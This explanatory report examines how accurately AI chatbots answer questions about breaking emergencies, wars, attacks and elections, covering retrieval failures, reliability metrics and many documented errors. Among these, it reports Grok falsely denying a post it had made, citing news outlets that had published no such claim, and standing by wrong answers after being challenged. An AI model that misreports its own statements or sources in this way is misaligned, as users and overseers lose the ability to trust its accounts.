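# How reliable are large language models on breaking events and emergencies, and when could governments and armed forces depend on them?

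## How does a chatbot answer a question about an event that is still unfolding?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. A chatbot is the product a user talks to, which combines the model with its maker's instructions, search tools and filters. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues report in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) that about 7% of the world's news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, used a chatbot for news each week in 2025. Some users ask about breaking events, whose basic facts are still unsettled or changing at the time. Chatbots have answered many of these questions correctly but some badly, such as those about the tsunami warning for Hawaii in July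 2025.

In this invented example, a wildfire is burning near a small town in California. At 2:10 in the afternoon the sheriff orders everyone to evacuate. At 5:30 he lifts the order for the streets east of the highway, but at 7:05, after the wind turns, he reimposes it on the whole town. At 7:10 a resident from the east side, waiting in a car park twenty miles away, asks a chatbot, "Is the evacuation order for my town still in force?" The right answer is yes, although for the east side it was no until five minutes earlier.

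### From memory to written answer

A language model answers from what it learned from its training text. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, explains on one of its cards that a model is not a database. It generates answers from probabilities and cannot itself look anything up. The training text also ends at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page, lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the other three models in its current range. Even a newly released model's training text is therefore months old and contains nothing about a fire that started this afternoon.

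A chatbot relying on memory alone should abstain, either by declining to answer or by telling the resident that it does not know. It may instead draw on information about an older fire near the same town. Or it may fabricate, which means presenting as fact a false statement that no source supports. For example, it may produce a fluent sentence with a time and the name of an office because announcements of this sort usually contain both.

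In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. The options included "not enough information". Without a search tool, the models chose that option on 43% to 77% of the questions, and 21% to 31% of the answers they did give were wrong. A resident asking about an emergency would not usually offer that option, so the models may well do worse in practice.

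Most chatbots can now search the web, but they don't always do so. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model "can choose to search the web or not", depending on the question. This "choice" is model output that triggers the search tool. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the instructions a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

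How well a chatbot answers also depends on how the question is worded. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus (roughly) the share on which it did not search and had no sound answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 when the question contained a time cue such as a year, "latest" or "today", and 0.57 to 0.58 when it did not. The resident's question contains none of the cues on the researchers' list. It does contain "still", which a person would immediately take to mean the question is about now, but a model may not. The study is preliminary. It ran each question once and tested models that companies have since replaced, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

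If the chatbot does search, the model first shortens the question to a brief query, replacing "my town" with a name taken from a location setting or from something the resident typed earlier. If it guesses the wrong town, the steps that follow will be wrong too. The tool then searches either the live web or saved copies of pages. OpenAI offers developers both, with live search as the default. The search tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, reads a stored snapshot by default, and if the page is not in the store, the model may tell the user so or "build a response based on the best information it has". A saved copy is fine for a question about the Eiffel Tower, but the resident would get the wrong answer from a copy of the sheriff's page saved at 6 p.m.

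The page that answers the question is probably obscure. Grist's *How to fact-check during and after a disaster* directs readers to the city, county or state emergency agency, or in smaller communities to the sheriff's office. A search for the town and the fire will also turn up television stations, national news and the neighbouring county's notices. Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories in February 2026, traced 71.5% of 1,497 errors to the search stage, where the chatbot found either nothing relevant or a page on the same topic with different details. They call an answer drawn from such a page "smart wrong" because it matches the page but is false.

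Retrieval means fetching pages and giving them to a model to answer from. In the last step, writing, the model again predicts likely words, now with those pages as part of its input. It composes a new sentence from several pages and what it learned in training, rather than copying the sheriff's. The links beneath the answer may not cover all of it. Amani and colleagues found claims that rested on pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited.

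Outdated pages are a particular danger at this stage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical questions, first without any document and then with a single page of genuine but outdated guidance. Of the 83 answers that were right without the page, 74 became wrong with it. This was a stress test in which the model had no newer page to contradict the old one. In a related experiment with four open models, giving the date of the question made little difference, but stating when the old guidance had stopped applying led the larger models to the current answer almost every time. Someone who posts a notice at 5:30 cannot know that it will stop applying at 7:05, so a person or a system has to find the later notice.

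The question can also mislead the chatbot. "Still in force" implies that the sheriff issued an order. If he had only advised people to be ready, a chatbot that accepted this false premise would confirm an order that never existed. When Suzgun and colleagues inserted a subtle falsehood into news questions, Grok 4's accuracy dropped from 96% to 70%, and GPT-5's from 88% to 19%.

### Four kinds of error

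An *outdated* answer used to be true, such as "The order no longer covers your street", which was correct at 6 p.m. but wrong by 7:10, when it could kill someone. A *fabricated* answer, such as "The sheriff lifted the order at 4 p.m.", was never true and has no source. An answer from a *wrong source* accurately reports a real page about something else, such as the next county's order. Such a mix-up is plausible. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* reports that in 2016 adjacent California counties issued a "voluntary evacuation" and a "mandatory evacuation" for the same wildfire. An answer can also be *true but missing a vital qualifier*. If a chatbot says at 6 p.m. that "The sheriff has lifted the order" but omits "east of the highway", it could send residents on the west side home into the fire.

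A check that catches one of these errors will miss another. Asking for a link exposes many fabrications but doesn't catch an outdated page, which also has a working link. A time stamp helps identify the outdated page but not information about the wrong county. The missing qualifier is the hardest to spot because the right source supports every word of the answer.

Nobody has established how common each kind of error is in an emergency. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, only 27 of the 1,497 errors were mainly a confusion of times and only 23 were mainly a dropped qualifier (the researchers' example is "proposed" versus "enacted"). They think the figure for times is too low because many such confusions were counted as wrong sources. Their questions also asked about fixed details in one day's articles, whereas an evacuation order can change as the emergency develops.

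### Accuracy, consistency, calibration and abstention

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. *Consistency* is whether it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. *Calibration* is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 80% confidence should mean 80% success. *Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known.

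Rabanser and colleagues turn two of these into formulas. For consistency, they run each question several times, take the share *p* of correct runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all questions. A question scores 1 if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the model gets it right half the time. This measures whether the model is consistently right or consistently wrong, which for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to whether it gives the same answer each time. For calibration, they group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

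Four invented chatbots, each of which gets ten questions ten times over, show how far the measures can come apart:

| Chatbot | Behaviour | Accuracy | Consistency | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine questions always right, one always wrong | 90% | 1.00 | 99% | 9 points | 0% |
| B | Every question right nine times in ten | 90% | 0.64 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
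| C | Every question right five times in ten | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| D | Four questions always right, abstains on six | 40% | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 60% |

A and B have the same accuracy but would cause different kinds of harm. If each question concerns a different town, A misinforms everybody in one town, with near-certainty, and a tester who asks about each town once will find the fault. B misinforms one resident in ten in every town, so a single test in any given town has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Asking B twice helps only a little, because its two answers to a yes-or-no question will disagree just 18% of the time. C is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than a coin flip. D has the lowest accuracy but never gives a false answer.

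Real results show the same problem. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested models without search, counting abstentions as wrong, Mistral Small scored 39% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 19%. But Mistral Small gave more than three times as many false answers, with about 35 wrong out of the 113 questions it answered, compared with about 10 out of 47 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Improving accuracy also doesn't automatically make models more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on tasks that involve acting as well as answering, and found only small gains in reliability.

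The formula does not cover whether a chatbot answers consistently when people word the same question differently, as frightened people often will. In July 2025 reporters tested a public chatbot from Cal Fire, California's wildfire agency, for CalMatters' *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot* (2025). When asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?", the chatbot gave a list. When the question used "go bag" instead, it gave a link or said it was not sure. It could not tell users about evacuation orders, and it was right only some of the time about who issues them. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, told CalMatters that with a fire coming "you do need both accuracy and consistency in the answer".

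### What makes a breaking event different

Most tests of chatbots assume that a question has one right answer. The resident's question has had three right answers since lunchtime, so a grader needs a time-stamped answer key that records what was officially known, and therefore the correct answer, at each moment. Without one, a grader working the next morning could mark a correct 6 p.m. answer as false, or an outdated 7:10 answer as true. A death toll can also match what is known when it is given and be badly misleading by the evening. The Los Angeles Times' *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren't helping* recounts that during the Texas floods of July 2025, Grok first gave 24 dead and in a later post "43+", and that the toll afterwards rose to at least 120.

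Early reports also conflict, and some are wrong even when no chatbot is involved. In Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, Amber Silver, a professor of emergency management, says that disasters are by nature urgent and full of uncertainty. The article cites a Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, in which an inaccurate map on Twitter set off an unnecessary mass evacuation. A chatbot that searches during such an event may well retrieve the bad map, and more searching may not help if fifty pages repeat the map and one corrects it.

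A newspaper can correct a misstated budget figure the next day with little harm done, but a resident who reads at 7:10 that the east side is open will be on the road by 7:15. An accurate answer at 7:40 is of no use unless the resident asks again. Even a correction that arrives in time sometimes fails to convince the user. KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026) is a journalist's account of sitting on a diverted plane next to a man whom Gemini had just told that Dallas-Fort Worth airport had no ground stop. The aviation authority's page showed one, and seconds later a flight attendant announced it. The man muttered that this was not the information he was getting. This is one anecdote, and it does not show which step failed. Nobody was hurt and the correct information was one search away, but an evacuee cannot count on either.

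Errors matter more when officials use chatbots, because a single false answer can reach a whole county under the government's name. An emergency manager in Alabama, for example, published a chatbot-made graphic of hurricane winds that an expert told Grist was inaccurate. Officials may also not know how often their tools make mistakes. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an American 911 centre whose staff had received no evaluation data for the AI translator that handles its emergency texts.

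## What have chatbots got wrong about disasters, attacks and wars as they happened?

### The tsunami warning for Hawaii

A question like the resident's about the evacuation order came up in real life on 29 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to a tsunami warning for Hawaii. Some people asked chatbots whether the warning still applied. The table gives the right answer at different times that day. Its times come from an article by Steven Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, and from the running log in Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025).

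| Hawaii time | Event | Was the warning in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | The earthquake strikes | Not yet issued |
| 2:43 p.m. | The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issues a warning for the whole state | Yes |
| 3:23 p.m. | The center cancels the warning, according to Grok | Yes |
| 3:30 p.m. | The log reports that the state emergency agency's website appears to be down | Yes |
| 4:28 p.m. | The log reports that the website is back | Yes |
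| 6:15 p.m. | The log reports the governor's repeated call to leave coastal areas | Yes |
| 7:10 to 7:17 p.m. | First waves due on Kauaʻi and Maui | Yes |
| 10:38 p.m. | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory | No, but an advisory was |

Grok replies in public when a user of the social network X tags it in a post. According to an SFGATE report carried in The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, it repeatedly told users that the tsunami warning was over. One post said that the center had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. At 3:23 the warning was 40 minutes old and the first wave was almost four hours away. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

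Grok's post gave 3:23 as the time of the cancellation, which may not be when Grok posted it. SFGATE says only that Grok wrote it on "Tuesday evening", which could mean evening in California, three hours ahead of Hawaiʻi. Either way, the claim stayed false until 10:38 p.m., when the center only downgraded the warning. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) is dated 30 July. Nobody seems to have recorded how long the false posts stayed up or where Grok got the time.

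There is no evidence that anyone stayed on a beach because of Grok. Businger reports no casualties or major damage, and the highest wave he lists was 5.7 feet, at Kahului on Maui. He thinks the authorities warned too broadly, since sirens sounded on south shores that saw no measurable wave. Grok's answer was still wrong, because users were asking whether a warning was in force, and the agency Grok named as its source had just issued one. A user who tried to check with the state agency at 3:30 might have found its website down.

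Users also complained that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that often appear above search results, gave wrong information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. This evidence is weaker, because SFGATE does not reproduce the summaries, and one critic who called the text "dangerously wrong" had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear. Google's spokesperson replied that Search updates automatically as new material comes in, and that it was now showing a dedicated alert for the tsunami. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson did not say whether the summaries had been wrong.

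### Blame for the Texas floods

Earlier that month, when nobody could yet say who was to blame for the toll of floods in central Texas, Grok blamed President Trump's cuts to the weather agencies, the Los Angeles Times reports. It said the cuts had impaired forecasts and contributed to inadequate alerts. After users attacked the post as "woke", Grok denied having written it, saying, "That screenshot is a fabrication—I never posted it." The new post repeated the figures for the cuts but said that no evidence yet tied them directly to deaths.

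The second post was closer to what people knew at the time, although its denial was false. A model can consult its earlier posts only if the product supplies them, so its account of what it said yesterday is not especially reliable. A few days later, ChatGPT answered "no" to a yes-or-no version of the question and cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press. That may have been too firm as well, since Republicans and Democrats were still arguing about whether the cuts had played a part. Grok did better with a simpler rumour, correctly rejecting the claim that a cloud-seeding company had caused the floods. The newspaper says chatbots are usually right when they check facts, but gives no figure.

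### Real strikes and the wrong pictures

In wartime many users ask a chatbot whether a picture or video is real. The chatbot then has to work out what the image shows, often from a blurred clip with a misleading caption, rather than find the latest evacuation notice.

During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok said that a video of wrecked aircraft showed the result of a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025) reports that the video came from Khartoum airport in Sudan. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found a copy posted on 31 March, more than a month before the fighting, and noticed that it showed only passenger planes, one with "Sudan" written on its tail. The strike was real. BOOM, another Indian fact-checker, notes that the Indian Army said it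 had targeted Nur Khan. A search for reports of the strike would therefore have supported the claim without establishing whether the video showed it.

Chowdhury (2025) collected more errors from the same conflict in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*. Grok mistook video game footage for a real dogfight, and an old wildfire in Chile for an Indian attack on the city of Sialkot. It also found "no evidence" of AI in a fake video of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. In one reply it wrongly identified the journalist Rana Ayyub as a woman whom police had arrested for alleged spying. Chowdhury adds that many of Grok's other checks were accurate. A false admission of losses could be dangerous between two nuclear powers, but there is no evidence that any of these answers influenced either government. It is unclear from the reports how long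 the errors went uncorrected.

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, collected the roughly 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to pick out those about the war, including indirect references such as mentions of Hezbollah. This left nearly 130,000, almost half of which dealt with misinformation and verification.

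The researchers looked closely at a few claims rather than marking all 130,000 posts as right or wrong. One claim concerned an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which drew over 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged others to check it with Grok, and when he tagged Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Users still tagged Grok 353 more times and received 312 replies. Before a community note (a correction that X users write and attach to a post) appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. The share was 34% including replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport.

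Grok sometimes gave contradictory replies within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut or Gaza because of lettering that Grok said was in the video, but the only words in it were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. If 34% of replies confirmed the damage and the rest did not, two users picked at random would have had about a 45% chance of getting conflicting answers. The earliest sign of the note is a screenshot from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, though a few replies still treated the footage as real.

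The 31% therefore applies to one video and does not measure Grok's accuracy across the war. Grok did much better on another viral claim, that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies and found that they consistently said the claim could not be verified. The same user had started the claim as an April Fool's joke.

### Real events dismissed as old or fake

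Chatbots also make the opposite mistake, telling people that a real event did not happen, or happened somewhere else years ago. In the summer of 2025, Grok did this with two news photographs of hungry girls in Gaza. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) confirmed that the first was a current picture from Gaza. Users relying on Grok had claimed it was taken in Iraq or Syria in 2014. The second showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, but Grok identified her as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok under fire for Gaza child image error*, people then accused a French member of parliament, Aymeric Caron, of spreading disinformation because he had posted the genuine picture. When users challenged Grok, it said it used verified sources, but it repeated the wrong answer the next day.

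The most serious case involved a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The strike killed 160 children and five staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). A user asked Grok when and where a video from the scene was filmed. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) sets out the replies in order. Grok first said that the video showed the aftermath of the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and cited an NBC broadcast as proof. When a user pointed out that the pictures did not match, Grok replied that they matched exactly and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later it told some users, correctly, that the video was from Minab.

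All three versions appeared within about 24 hours, and all were worded confidently. An investigative reporter, Nilo Tabrizy, had matched the building to a site in Minab, and DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) also confirmed that the footage was genuine. Grok had told users that a video published by the Spanish news agency Efe, which had reported the strike, was an old clip from Kabul. A commentary in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) says that a committee of Efe's staff received a great deal of abuse when it complained, and that the correction never spread as widely as the error.

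Corrections sometimes fail even when they come from inside the company. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes a real video of fire running along drainage canals in Tehran after Israeli strikes. Grok said it showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users attached notes and posted footage of the 2017 fire. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then told Grok to revise its answer in light of the note, but Grok replied that it had checked again and the clip still matched the wildfire. In the airport case of 2025, however, Grok's replies became more accurate after a note appeared. On 5 March, while such errors were circulating, Elon Musk told people to use Grok to "fact check" any post.

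Grok's answers also varied with the language of the question. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok gave two different wrong answers about an AI-generated video of a missile barrage. Asked in English, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date, while in Arabic it said the video was linked to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He advises asking it to describe only what is visible, and never simply "Is this real?"

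Grok was also sometimes useful in the same war. Some of its replies that cited Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, correctly placed the Minab footage. ASL19 found that Grok's references to Factnameh rose from three on 27 February to 214 on 1 March, and reached 560 in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April. But ASL19 did not publish how many of the 560 were right, and it has an interest in showing that its work reaches people.

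### Suspects, victims and heroes

After an attack, a chatbot can falsely accuse an innocent person. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Authorities did not name a suspect until 12 September, so the right answer before then was that the name was not publicly known. CBS News found ten Grok posts from that period that named the wrong person. Some accused Michael Mallinson, whom Grok described as a registered Democrat from Utah. The AI Incident Database reproduces a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which shows Grok attributing this to "verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, though none of them had reported it.

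Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto, was in the city when Kirk was shot. He said he was "shocked" by the thousands of posts calling him the culprit, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Users had started the rumour before Grok repeated it, so nobody can say how many of those posts Grok caused. Grok eventually posted that it had identified the wrong man, but by then his name and face had spread widely on X.

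Grok also denied that the shooting had happened. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* recounts an exchange in which a user asked whether Kirk could have survived and Grok answered that he "survives this one easily". When another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok called the real video an edited meme, and it repeated this when a third user challenged it. CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after Kirk's death in which Grok described him as alive, long after news organisations had confirmed that he was dead.

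Other companies' products also made mistakes about the killing. A bot on X run by Perplexity, an AI search company, called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about Kirk's death was fake. Late on Thursday, a Google AI Overview wrongly identified Hunter Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. Kozak was an innocent witness and the last person to ask Kirk a question. The false statement no longer appeared for the same search on Friday morning.

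Grok gave a false name for the man who wrestled a gun from one of the attackers at Sydney's Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. The attack, on a Hanukkah event, killed 15 people. The man was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the false name to a website registered that same day, which credited Edward Crabtree, who does not exist. The magazine Information Age reported that Grok correctly named Ahmed when a user asked for the hero's real name. After a second user pasted in text from the fake article, Grok credited Crabtree and added that the prime minister had visited him.

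Grok then repeated the false name in answers to other people, including someone asking about a children's book. The first false reply came early on Monday morning. Grok's answers gradually improved as users corrected it, though Crabtree's name still appeared occasionally. When Information Age asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and explained where the false name had come from. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) also reports repeated misidentification by Grok.

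Grok also made errors about Bondi that had nothing to do with the fake website. *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, lists several. Grok described the video of Ahmed disarming the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and said a photograph of Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage of Hamas. It said another scene from the attack showed a cyclone earlier that year, but corrected this after a user asked it to look again. It also called a genuine photograph of a bloodied survivor "staged" or "fake", and users shared the reply to support the claim that he was an actor who had faked his injuries.

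### How the companies responded

Most reporters who asked X or xAI about Grok got no real answer. X did not respond to SFGATE, CBS News or RTÉ, and xAI did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. After the Bondi attack, xAI sent AFP and Information Age an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Grok replied "We'll improve accuracy" to one person who complained about the tsunami posts, but the chatbot generated that reply, so it was hardly a commitment from xAI.

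Perplexity told CBS News that it never claims to be 100% accurate and that its X bot lacked improvements made to other parts of its technology. It then removed the bot from X. Google told CBS News, without giving figures, that the great majority of searches about the killing returned accurate answers. It said its systems might have misread web pages or missed context as the news changed.

Even a quick correction can miss many people who have already seen a false post. Half of the engagement with a viral post can come within two hours, before most checks are finished, according to Beaty (2025) in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

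### Why so many of the known cases involve Grok

Most of the cases above come from Grok, but this doesn't show that Grok is less accurate than its rivals. Grok answers on a public network, where any reporter can find, count and screenshot its replies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mostly answer in private. KSFR could report Gemini's error about the airport ground stop only because the man who received it was sitting next to a journalist.

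The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) made a fairer comparison by putting the same questions to several products. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publishing their article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Of the 33 entries on their list from before publication, 23 involve Grok, 21 involve at least one Gemini model and nine involve ChatGPT.

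These counts can't be used to rank the products either, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, and Gemini had three models in the test and so three chances to appear in each entry. But they show that the other companies' products make the same sort of mistake. In March 2026, for example, people on X passed off a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok accepted this claim. ChatGPT said that the video matched footage of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, first posted on 26 October 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also called it old footage from October 2024. Grok also told users that a real photograph of the Glasgow fire was made with AI, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

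Publishing a correction helped in some cases but not all. All the models that had labelled a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave the right answer once Full Fact's article was online. But Grok still labelled a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer channels, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which is a serious objection if a model never saw the picture it was asked to judge. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when staff retested them. But Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted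 it, when the corrections were already online, so the results are weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered while the claims were new.

Public incident registers don't solve the problem, because they depend largely on the press. The entry on the Kirk killing in the OECD's register lists twelve news articles, six with nearly the same headline, and software wrote the explanations of why each article counts as an incident. The registers do include errors by other products when someone publishes them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* covers Gemini and Grok, which reportedly said that a real photograph of graves dug for the Minab victims showed a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia.

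Chatbots may have made far more errors than have been reported. In June 2025 MPR News (2025) noted that neither social media companies nor chatbot makers had shared data on how often people use chatbots to ask about current events. X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. Only one chatbot error from the hurricanes of autumn 2026 seems to have surfaced so far, the Alabama wind graphic that Grist reported, and it surfaced because an official published it. People in the path of those storms may have received many wrong answers on their phones or none at all.

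## What have chatbots got wrong about elections and about settled history?

### The ballot deadlines of 2024

President Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing Grok's false claim that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. This implied that Vice President Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more* (2024). In fact, parties could still change their candidates in all nine states.

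On 5 August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee elections in their states, sent Elon Musk an open letter (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They wrote that Grok had repeated the claim for more than a week, until a correction on 31 July. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but copies of its answer had reached millions of people, though nobody seems to know how many believed it.

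The secretaries asked X to send election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. OpenAI had already agreed to do this with ChatGPT. X changed Grok later in August (Fernando, 2024), and it began sending people who asked about elections to Vote.gov, a federal site (The Decoder, 2024). The change didn't make Grok's own answers more accurate. Vote.gov is mainly about registering to vote, so people could not have learned there whether a party could still replace its candidate.

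### Why a wrong deadline is a different kind of error

Unlike an evacuation order, a voter registration deadline is set by state law well in advance, and the office that enforces it publishes the date. The confusion of a breaking event therefore can't excuse a chatbot's wrong answer, and a tester can check the answer against an official web page without a time-stamped answer key.

Election questions are hard because rules differ between the 50 US states and thousands of smaller jurisdictions, and many change from one election to the next. Chatbots are therefore likely to give answers that are outdated or drawn from the wrong source.

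A voter given the wrong deadline may also get no warning until the election office rejects the form, whereas someone driving towards a wildfire may see smoke. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude gave a voter in Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November 2026, as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. A deadline that is a few days too early does less harm, since the voter just acts sooner. Grok's error in 2024 was worse than that because it said the deadline had already passed, which gives people a reason not to try.

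### From the first test to the 2026 midterms

Early in 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a research collaboration, and the newsroom Proof News tested five models on voting questions. More than 40 US election officials, along with AI researchers and journalists, asked 26 questions and rated the 130 answers. They found 51% inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections*. One wrong answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. GPT-4 did best, with about 19% of its answers wrong, the Las Vegas Sun reports. The sample was small and the models are now very old, so the test is useful mainly as a starting point.

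Several groups tested newer products before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in two rounds. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, ran two tests. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes the earlier one, and AFP covered the later one. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, collected answers in October, and NPR reported the results.

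| Test | Date | Products | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | Google AI and ChatGPT | A claim that official sites contradict | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | Google AI and ChatGPT | The same | 0% |
| Forum AI, in The Star | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
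| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, asked in English | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 12% |
| IFPG, in NPR | October 2026 | Seven products | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, in AFP | Later in 2026 | Eight models | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Almost 40% |

Error rates range from zero to almost 40%, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the testers asked and how they marked the answers. Forum AI asked about candidates as well as voting rules, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single factual error. For example, when its researchers asked why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North Carolina, Claude listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials, confusing him with someone else. That mistake would not stop anyone from voting. IFPG counted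 errors that could mislead voters separately, and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

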